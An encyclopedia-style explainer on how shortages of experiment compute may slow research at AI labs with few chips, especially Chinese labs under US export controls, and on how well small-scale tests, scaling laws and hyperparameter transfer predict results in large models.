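# Experiment compute and the speed of research at AI labs with few chips

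## Experiment compute and the claim that it limits research speed

Experiment compute is the computing power that an AI developer uses for research and development, excluding the final training runs of the models it releases. It covers trial runs, comparisons between designs, synthetic data generation, and models that fail or are never released. According to one account of the competition between AI labs, labs with few advanced chips, especially Chinese labs under US export controls, are slowed more by a shortage of experiment compute than by any limit on the size of a single training run. This claim is about how fast a lab learns to build better models, which is separate from the older worry that a lab with few chips cannot train one very large model.

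The best-known figure in the debate is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, reported as the cost of training its model DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024). This was for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run and left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

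Many comparisons dropped that qualification. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a US House committee, Allen (2025) objected to comparing $5 million for DeepSeek with hundreds of millions for American firms, because the $5 million leaves out the experiments that came before the training run. Allen also said the figure excluded post-training, but this is incorrect, since DeepSeek's cost table lists $10,000 for it. The table does not list the cost of developing the internal reasoning model, from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used as training data for V3.

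### Three uses for the same chips

A lab uses its chips for final training runs, experiments and inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, defines a model's final training run as the run that produced the released version, including post-training. Experiments are the rest of research and development, and together with final runs they make up a lab's R&D compute. Inference is the running of a trained model, for example to answer users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took less than half of this spending at all three companies they examined. They measured money, and caution that experiments often get less computation per dollar than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs crash and researchers stop to debug. A job's utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that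 it achieves.

A lab can use less compute for its final training runs while using more for experiments, so looking only at final runs can wrongly suggest that it is cutting back. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains why GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, since OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

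Standard experiments include ablations and hyperparameter sweeps. An ablation removes or changes one component to measure what it contributes. A hyperparameter sweep is a set of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers do much of this work on proxy models, which are small models used to test an idea before trying it on a large one.

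DeepSeek's report describes a test of whether a model learns better when it predicts two tokens (pieces of text) ahead instead of one. DeepSeek trained two models with 15.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and two with 228.7 billion. The models in each pair had the same data and design, except that only one had the extra prediction task. On HumanEval, a coding test, the task raised the score from 20.7 to 26.8 in the small pair and from 44.5 to 53.7 in the large one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it raised the small model's score by 3.3 points but lowered the large one's by 0.9. A lab that had trained only the small pair would have wrongly expected the task to raise MMLU scores at the larger size.

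The compute for such a test can be estimated in FLOP, the usual unit, which are single arithmetic operations. Total FLOP measures the size of a run, and FLOP per second measures the capacity of hardware. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same rule, the four ablation models together took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of that. DeepSeek ran a second four-model test of similar size on a new way of spreading work across the model's parts. Testing these two design choices therefore took roughly a tenth as much compute as the pre-training itself, and this counts only tests that succeeded and that DeepSeek chose to publish.

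Labs run experiments to make algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets them reach a given capability with less compute. Research velocity is the rate at which a lab finds and confirms improvements that work in its own models.

### Why Chinese labs are the main case

On October 7, 2022, the US government barred sales to China of chips above set thresholds of processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but performed nearly as well as the originals, and the government blocked those too in October 2023, as Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). The controls have since widened, most recently with a November 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, aimed at remote access through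 data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the leading developers "compute-rich" and labs with around a tenth of their compute "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), two of the better-known Chinese developers, combined.

### The claim as three premises

The claim that experiment compute limits research speed predates most effects of the export controls. In May 2023, when Chinese firms could still buy H800s legally, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng discussed it in an interview, translated in Yu Lili's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Liang said that a lab replicating others' work could train a model in a few tries, or adapt an existing one, at very low cost. Research cost more because it required "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", and so more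 computing power and stronger staff. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) extended the point to national advantage, arguing that with more advanced chips, American companies can run far more experiments than their competitors. The full claim depends on three premises.

1. A lab must run many experiments for each improvement that it ends up using.
2. A lab that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements.
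3. A compute-poor lab cannot make up the shortfall by other means.

The least disputed of these claims is that improvements take many experiments, though numbers are scarce. Allen says "hundreds of experiments" went into DeepSeek-V3 but gives no source for the number. The size of the experiments also matters. A thousand runs on tiny proxy models may use less compute than one ablation at 228.7 billion parameters, so a lab could have enough compute for many small tests but too little to confirm that anything works at full scale. For this reason, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total operations used to develop an innovation from the hardware capacity its developers needed.

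A lab that runs a tenth of the experiments should still find more than a tenth of the improvements, because researchers who must choose will drop the least promising tests first. One commenter on the forum version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that, with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would run perhaps half as fast. If the relation is a power law, that guess implies that the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.43, and a tenfold shortage would slow a lab by a factor of about 2.7. The same commenter expected a much larger slowdown, by a factor of about 3.5 for the same fivefold cut, once AI systems do all the research, because the researchers would then need chips too. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate how a lab with a tenth of the chips could be slowed by much less than a factor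 of ten.

Most of the disagreement concerns the premise about other means. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with little compute to close the gap: invent better methods faster than its rivals, replicate their findings, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). Each narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rivals. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI's author judged that distillation narrows the gap severalfold but probably does not close it, and doubted that the other two methods help labs with little compute much more than their rivals.

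Copying also makes it harder to judge whether a lab is slow. A lab can read about a method, confirm it with a few runs, and release strong models on schedule while discovering little itself. Such a lab is evidence that limited experiment compute slows original discovery, but also evidence against the claim that it delays good models. Research velocity as defined above counts copied improvements once a lab has confirmed them in its own models, so a fair test has to record where each improvement came from.

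### What would follow if something else were scarce

Policy writing tends to treat the possible bottlenecks as one. A 2026 Hudson Institute text, for example, says that advanced compute determines the ability to "train larger models, run more experiments, and deploy more powerful systems". All of that can be true, but shortages of compute for training, experiments and deployment would have different observable effects. Here, a constraint binds if loosening it alone would speed up the lab.

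If experiment compute limits research speed, a lab would develop new ideas slowly even when it has more than enough chips for a final training run. Promising methods would wait in a queue or go into models only partly tested, and the lab would rely on designs that others have already shown to work. It would use extra chips for research before using them to train a bigger model.

If a chip shortage mainly limits the size of training runs, ideas should arrive at the usual pace while models stay small. This was the thinking behind the 2022 US export controls. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), US officials had been watching scaling laws, the observed tendency of capabilities to improve with larger training runs. DeepSeek-V3 appears to fit this pattern, but it is limited evidence for it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance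 capabilities* compares the model's 2.788 million H800 hours with about 30.84 million hours on the stronger H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's report described many new methods. The run may have been small by choice as much as by necessity. It used 2,048 H800s for less than two months, while CSIS relays an estimate from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H800s in early 2025, along with other chips. The record of one inventive lab also can't establish how many more ideas it would have found with ten times the hardware.

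If a lab is short of chips mainly because it has to serve users, growth in usage leaves less compute for research. Progress should then slow after a jump in usage and recover when the lab adds serving capacity. DeepSeek halted new sign-ups after its popularity surged in January 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips was far more likely. That July, AI Frontiers concluded that chip export controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models but might be hampering their deployment. It based this conclusion largely on benchmark scores, which don't show whether a lab copied its methods or developed them itself.

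These shortages are hard to tell apart because a chip can usually switch from one job to another. A well-run lab moves chips around until an extra one would be worth about the same in any use, and then all three shortages limit the lab at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large lab has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 10 for its final run and 90 for experiments. A small lab with 10 units could match the final run only by giving up experiments altogether. If it settles for a run half that size, it keeps 5 units for experiments, an eighteenth of the large lab's 90. Pressure to keep up in model size thus turns a tenfold gap in chips into a wider gap in experiments, and the small lab ends up with both a modest model and a long queue for experiments.

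Another possible explanation is a lack of capital, which has little to do with how a lab divides its chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists far less access to capital, along with export controls and weaker domestic chips, among the reasons Chinese labs, particularly startups, lack compute. If capital is the main limit, lifting the controls would change little, and underfunded Western labs should have the same problems. Liang, whose company is backed by a hedge fund, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on chips were. A startup without such a backer might answer differently.

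Talent is another candidate. Epoch AI's author thinks the compute-rich labs probably have the best researchers, and puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A lab short of talent would get fewer improvements out of the same experiments, so new chips would help it less than the claim implies. Willingness to take risks could help or hurt a lab with few chips. Scarcity may push it toward long shots that would save a lot of compute, while a rich lab keeps to proven recipes because a failed giant run costs it far more. But a cautious lab with few chips might only follow other labs, and would continue to do so even if it got more chips.

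### What each kind of evidence could decide

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) states that restricting hardware could meaningfully slow AI development if new algorithms need matching increases in computing power. If new algorithms can produce large gains with little compute, the restrictions will have much less effect than their designers expected.

Controlled tests that train the same method at several sizes show whether small runs predict the results of large ones, and so whether a lab with few chips can do its research at small scale. The record of published innovations gives a rough estimate of how much compute each discovery took, but it leaves out the unpublished failures along the way. Company accounts show how much labs spend on experiments, but not what they would have found with a larger budget, and much of the spending may be wasted.

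Economic models can help show whether fewer experiments lead to fewer improvements, because they estimate how easily researchers' work can replace compute. Those estimates are only as good as the data on past research behind them. Testimony from people inside Chinese labs comes closest to identifying the scarce resource, because they know what they have to wait for. But they also have reasons to blame chips. A chip shortage is a more comfortable explanation for falling behind than weak ideas, and complaining about it might persuade the US government to allow more sales.

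US export controls don't restrict Western labs, so they could not explain a link between experiment budgets and results among those labs. But labs with more money also tend to have more staff and chips, and any of the three may be why they do better. Unlike the other evidence, the delays at Chinese labs in late 2026 show a change over time as chip supply tightened. A delay would support the claim only if it happened because the lab could not run some of its research, rather than because it lacked the chips for a final training run, had to serve users, or could no longer copy a foreign model's outputs.

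## How ideas are tested, and whether small tests are enough

A change to an AI model's design has to pass several tests before a lab will use it in a final training run. It has to beat the current design on a small model, keep its advantage on larger ones, and work with the other changes the lab plans to make. Each stage takes more compute per run than the one before, so labs test many ideas on small models and few on large ones. How much a chip shortage slows research therefore depends on how well results on small models predict results on large ones.

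### From proposal to final run

An optimizer is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters during training. For years most labs used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole matrices of parameters at once. A lab deciding whether to switch from AdamW to Muon, for example, would start with an ablation on a proxy model, training it once with each optimizer and keeping the data and design the same.

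A comparison of two optimizers is fair only if both have good settings, so each needs its own hyperparameter sweep. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals and found that earlier work had often neglected this step. When they tuned only the learning rate in a common recipe taken from GPT-3, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Papers on several new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, but many of those claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

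Chance also affects the results, because two runs of the same recipe end with different scores if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained billion-parameter models three times each and found that accuracy on most benchmarks could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. A one-point gain in a single run may therefore be due to chance, so researchers repeat the runs that matter. Stopping runs early to save compute is also risky. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers could change late in training, when the learning rate falls.

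An idea that passes small tests is tested on larger models, and then in a trial run close to full size with all the other accepted changes. The lab has to test the changes together because their gains overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of well-known improvements one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but combining all the improvements in one model gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

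Rehearsals also expose faults that small models don't have. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, describes one such fault. After finding that Muon beat AdamW at equal compute, Moonshot used Muon to train a mid-size model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. The model's attention logits, which set how strongly one token draws on another, soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the responsible weights whenever the logits cross a threshold. With that fix, it trained Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, the measure of prediction error.

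Most ideas fail somewhere along this path. The compute used to test them should be counted as part of what it takes to find the ideas that succeed, because the lab could not have known in advance which would work. If one idea in ten works, each improvement takes ten tests on average. Idle time and crashed jobs should be counted too. If a cluster does no useful work for a fifth of the time, the same experiments take 25% more cluster time, although their FLOP count stays the same.

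### A worked example

The number of runs in this example is invented, but the arithmetic for each run is realistic. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An H800 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 30% utilization it delivers about 297 trillion, so the run takes about 112 GPU-hours. A run with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times as many GPU-hours. The final run in the example is about as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

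| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 1 billion | 20 billion | 112 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
| Medium tests | 10 billion | 200 billion | 11,200 | 500 | 5.6 million |
| Rehearsals | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.1 million | 2 | 2.2 million |
| Final run | about 160 billion | about 3.2 trillion | 2.8 million | 1 | 2.8 million |

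The total is about 11.8 million GPU-hours, and the final run takes about a quarter of it. The 10,000 small tests take only a tenth, while the 500 medium tests take almost half. Cutting 9,000 of the small tests would not free enough GPU-hours for one rehearsal.

This program would keep about 1,340 H800s busy for a year. A lab with a tenth of the chips has 134 H800s, or about 1.2 million GPU-hours a year. Using all its chips, the lab would need more than eleven months for one rehearsal at 100 billion parameters, nearly two and a half years for the final run, and ten years for the full program.

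To finish in a year, the small lab has to scale back its plan. It could shrink everything in proportion, with 1,000 small tests, 50 medium ones, two smaller rehearsals and a final run of 280,000 GPU-hours. Because compute grows with both parameters and tokens, the final model would still have about 50 billion parameters, roughly a third as many as the large lab's. The number of ideas the lab can check would fall further. If each idea needs ten medium tests, the large lab can check 50 and the small lab 5. If the small lab doubles its final run to keep up in model size, it has to give up both rehearsals and about five medium tests, and it starts its largest run without having tried all the changes together.

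The small lab would also have to run its medium tests one at a time. Each would fill its cluster for three and a half days, so 50 would take almost half the year. The large lab can run ten at the same time and use the results to plan the next ten.

Real labs divide their compute differently, but they face the same choice. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave an example at a Beijing summit in January 2026, in a talk translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). His team was short of resources for pre-training and, as he put it, "you can't run every experiment on 7B", so it tested ideas on an internal model of 1.8 billion parameters, the first of Qwen's small models. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run at 7 billion takes as much compute as 15 at 1.8 billion. A junior colleague later proposed releasing the smaller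 model. Lin thought it was almost unusable, but the colleague pointed out that many graduate students couldn't afford experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model either, and that a smaller one would let them graduate on time.

### Why reinforcement-learning experiments cost so much

The example leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model has to write out its attempts, often at great length, before it can learn from them, so a run includes a large amount of inference, which the six-FLOP rule doesn't count. Chips may also sit idle until the longest attempts finish.

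*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about a third of the small lab's yearly total in the example. By comparison, DeepSeek listed only 5,000 GPU-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training. The researchers wanted to be able to judge a method from the early part of a run. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula:

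r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the starting success rate, C the compute spent so far, A the ceiling that the method approaches, B how quickly it gets there, and C_mid the compute at which it has made half of its total gain. The difference between A and B matters because a method that learns quickly at first may have a low ceiling. Allowing the model to give longer answers, for example, raises the ceiling but slows early progress, so it would look worse in a short test.

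The curve predicted well, but its predictions did not extend far beyond the data used to fit it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 100,000. A lab that used this method to reject a bad idea would save half the GPU-hours of the run. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Model size had the largest effect of anything they varied, and the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A lab that can only experiment on small models therefore needs more of this compute to make the same progress.

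Researchers can extrapolate further in simpler settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents to play two video games and predicted the results of jobs up to a hundred times larger. They did this partly by replacing the usual average score with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, which followed a smoother trend. Even then, in one of the games, the best model size for a given amount of compute rose at some points and fell at others as compute grew.

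### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that testing many settings at full size takes too much compute for models approaching trillions of parameters. Labs instead find the best settings on small models and convert them for the large one, which researchers call hyperparameter transfer. They either fit a trend to the best settings at several sizes, or build the model so that the same base settings work at every size.

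The best-known way to keep settings stable is maximal update parametrization, or μP, which aims to make one training step change each layer's output by about the same amount whatever the layer's width. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the rule for several optimizers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate η at every step. Each unit adds up contributions from its d inputs, and the weight changes tend to push that sum in the same direction, so the unit's output moves by about η × d. To keep that movement constant, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. If the best rate for a hidden layer is 0.008 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

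The compute savings can be large. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training the larger model. For the small lab's final run in the example above, 7% would be about 20,000 GPU-hours, which is less than two medium tests would use.

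However, the theory behind the rule originally covered width, and doesn't guarantee that settings will transfer across changes in batch size or training length. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tested μP on image models, using a learning rate chosen on a 12-layer proxy. That rate worked well on wider models of similar depth but not on a much deeper one. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, though the theory predicts the same weakness. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP helps mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the approach to all the dimensions in its title, and shows that the best settings for a short run need adjusting for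 a longer one.

Fitting a trend to the best settings is simpler but takes many runs. For *Predictable Scale* (2025), researchers at the Chinese developer StepFun and their collaborators trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total. They found that the best learning rate follows a power law in parameters and data, while the best batch size depends mainly on data. On test cases, settings from their formula came within 0.09% of the best result from an exhaustive search. The study took nearly a million H800 hours, more than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's official training run needed. StepFun published the formula, so other labs can use it without repeating the search. A lab with an unusual design may still need to fit its own formula. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) presents an algorithm for this that picks each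 new run by how much uncertainty it removes per unit of compute. The algorithm reached accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute of a grid search.

A good idea can seem less useful at larger scale if its settings are transferred incorrectly from small models to large ones. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup over AdamW from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, which might lead a lab to conclude that Muon would be useless at full size. Qiu and colleagues attributed such results to the choice of settings. When they scaled the learning rate by μP and reduced weight decay in proportion to width, Muon and two related optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

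The two teams' setups differ too much to settle the matter, and neither team went far beyond a billion parameters. Small errors in loss also cause large errors in estimated speedups. In language modeling, loss falls with compute raised to a power as small as 0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05). A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a real speedup or create a false one.

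### How often small runs pick the right option

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the strongest recent case that small tests can work. They relied on scaling laws for loss. A common form is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens, and ε the loss that would remain however large the model became. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from small runs, and η here has nothing to do with the learning rate. Once they have the constants, they can put in the size of a planned model and read off its expected loss.

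Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that the problem was poor tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need wide searches because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

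Even a search this wide takes little compute, since one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Doing 256 runs at each of the four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would take about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run. The saving in GPU-hours is smaller, because tiny models don't fully use a modern chip, but almost any lab could still run the search.

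To demonstrate this approach, the team examined a question that had occupied researchers for nearly three years: whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should normalize its internal values before or after each block of computation. Their small runs favored normalizing before, which the field eventually adopted. The whole comparison used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and when they extended each design's law separately far beyond the sizes they had tested, normalizing after the block appeared to work better. Estimates of ε, which determines the result of such long-range comparisons, varied widely from one sample of runs to another. The team advises trusting the laws only near the sizes that researchers have measured.

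They also limit their claim to changes in the model. Models trained on the same data that reach equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so loss is a good stand-in for what a lab cares about. This no longer holds when the data change.

Choosing training data is one of a lab's most important decisions, and Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models can guide it. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and compared the datasets in pairs. Using models with 150 million parameters, the researchers could pick the better dataset for the billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, with about 2% of the larger model's compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute. Predictions were much more accurate when the researchers measured the probability a model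 gave to correct answers instead of counting how many it got right. On several benchmarks, they could then pick the better dataset more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

A lab that made ten such choices would expect to get about two wrong, although the errors may mostly involve datasets that are nearly equal. Some of the errors also come from how labs run the test. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. Data teams usually train every small test model with the same settings, but the team that trains the large model then tunes the settings to the chosen data.

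To make small proxy models rank datasets more reliably, Wang and colleagues train them with a very low learning rate. At each step, the benefit of learning in a useful direction grows in proportion to the learning rate, while side effects from the curvature of the loss grow with its square. Cutting the rate by a factor of 30 therefore reduces the benefit by a factor of 30 and the side effects by a factor of 900, so the results mainly reflect the quality of the data. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a tuned billion-parameter model above 0.95.

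A proxy can still be too small. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) showed that data choices mostly affect large and small models alike, even with a 175-fold difference in compute, but that much smaller proxies sometimes failed. For some decisions, even a small difference in size can change which option is best. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times a model should see the same data when data is scarce. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. Larger models can memorize repeated text more easily, which may explain the reversal.

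The best post-training algorithm also depends on the test conditions. In about 240 runs at four sizes up to 7 billion parameters, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that it changed with model size, task and even how answers were scored. Variants of the training objective, which researchers publish in large numbers, changed results by about one percentage point, while model size changed them by about fifty. The study had to leave out one reinforcement-learning method at the two largest sizes because each run needed two GPUs.

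### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

More small runs can fix noise and poor tuning. Scale-dependent innovations are harder to test, because a small run can measure their benefit correctly at that size and still be a poor guide to their benefit at a larger one. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago set out to separate these methods, which they call compute-dependent, from compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any size. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the new one.

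The estimated gain, based on published results, was 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Both were classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods had smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order. If these estimates are right, a lab confined to small models could keep finding improvements but would tend to miss the biggest ones.

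The team then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training of the larger model. A gain above 1 means a method reached the baseline's final loss in fewer steps.

| Method | What it does | Class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps internal values in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
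| Rotary embeddings | Encode word order by rotation | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less data movement | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares parts of attention to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Looks at only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

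A lab with only the smaller model would have rejected multi-query and sparse attention, which made training less efficient at that size. At 110 million parameters, they made it only slightly less efficient. The supposedly independent methods lost much of their advantage at the larger size, where their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Two sizes so close together can't show whether it would keep falling. The measure also misses some reductions in training time. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which matters a great deal to a lab with few chips, but its gain was 1.00 because the number of steps stayed the same.

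Two of the reported gains also conflict with the paper's definition, under which any method that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the baseline's 3.542, but the paper gives their gains as 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful between the two sizes, which would support the theory more strongly than the authors claimed. The experiment had no result for mixture-of-experts designs, which the team considered impractical at this scale.

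One estimate is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later removed well-known innovations one at a time from a small transformer. They found that most saved less than half the compute, and that together the innovations made training less than ten times more efficient. Adding estimates for methods they did not test brought the total to less than a hundred times.

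To find the rest, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to the balance between parameters and data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate in transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017, so those improvements helped about equally at every size tested.

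The 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. Training the researchers' largest transformer on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while their figure for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²², over 100,000 times more. A small error in either slope would therefore change the result a lot. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTMs. When they varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the two changes kept a majority share.

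Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute can hinder discovery as well as the use of discoveries, since an important method may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. But they detected the transformer's steeper slope with models of under 30 million parameters, so a lab that tests an idea at several small sizes and looks at the trend can spot a scale-dependent method that one test would miss. However, they studied a mature design with well-known settings, and a new idea in its first rough version might not show such a clear trend.

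Trends can also mislead well-funded researchers. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan used small models to study how to divide extra compute between parameters and data, and concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Labs followed this advice and trained large models on too little text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, and this correction led to the 3.7-fold gain. Later work traced the error partly to choices that mattered only in small models, such as how to count certain parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate. OpenAI made the mistake despite having far more compute than most labs, but it took larger experiments to reveal it.

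Data may matter more than any of these design changes. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported experiments that combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used by one small test in the example above, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The design figure is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' small gains, but the data figure is hard to square with a study they cite, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats data quality and a handful of scale-dependent changes as two possible explanations for most measured progress. If data is the larger part, a lab with few chips is better off, because it can compare datasets on small models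 with fair accuracy. However, the Dwarkesh Podcast piece warns that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from messier text.

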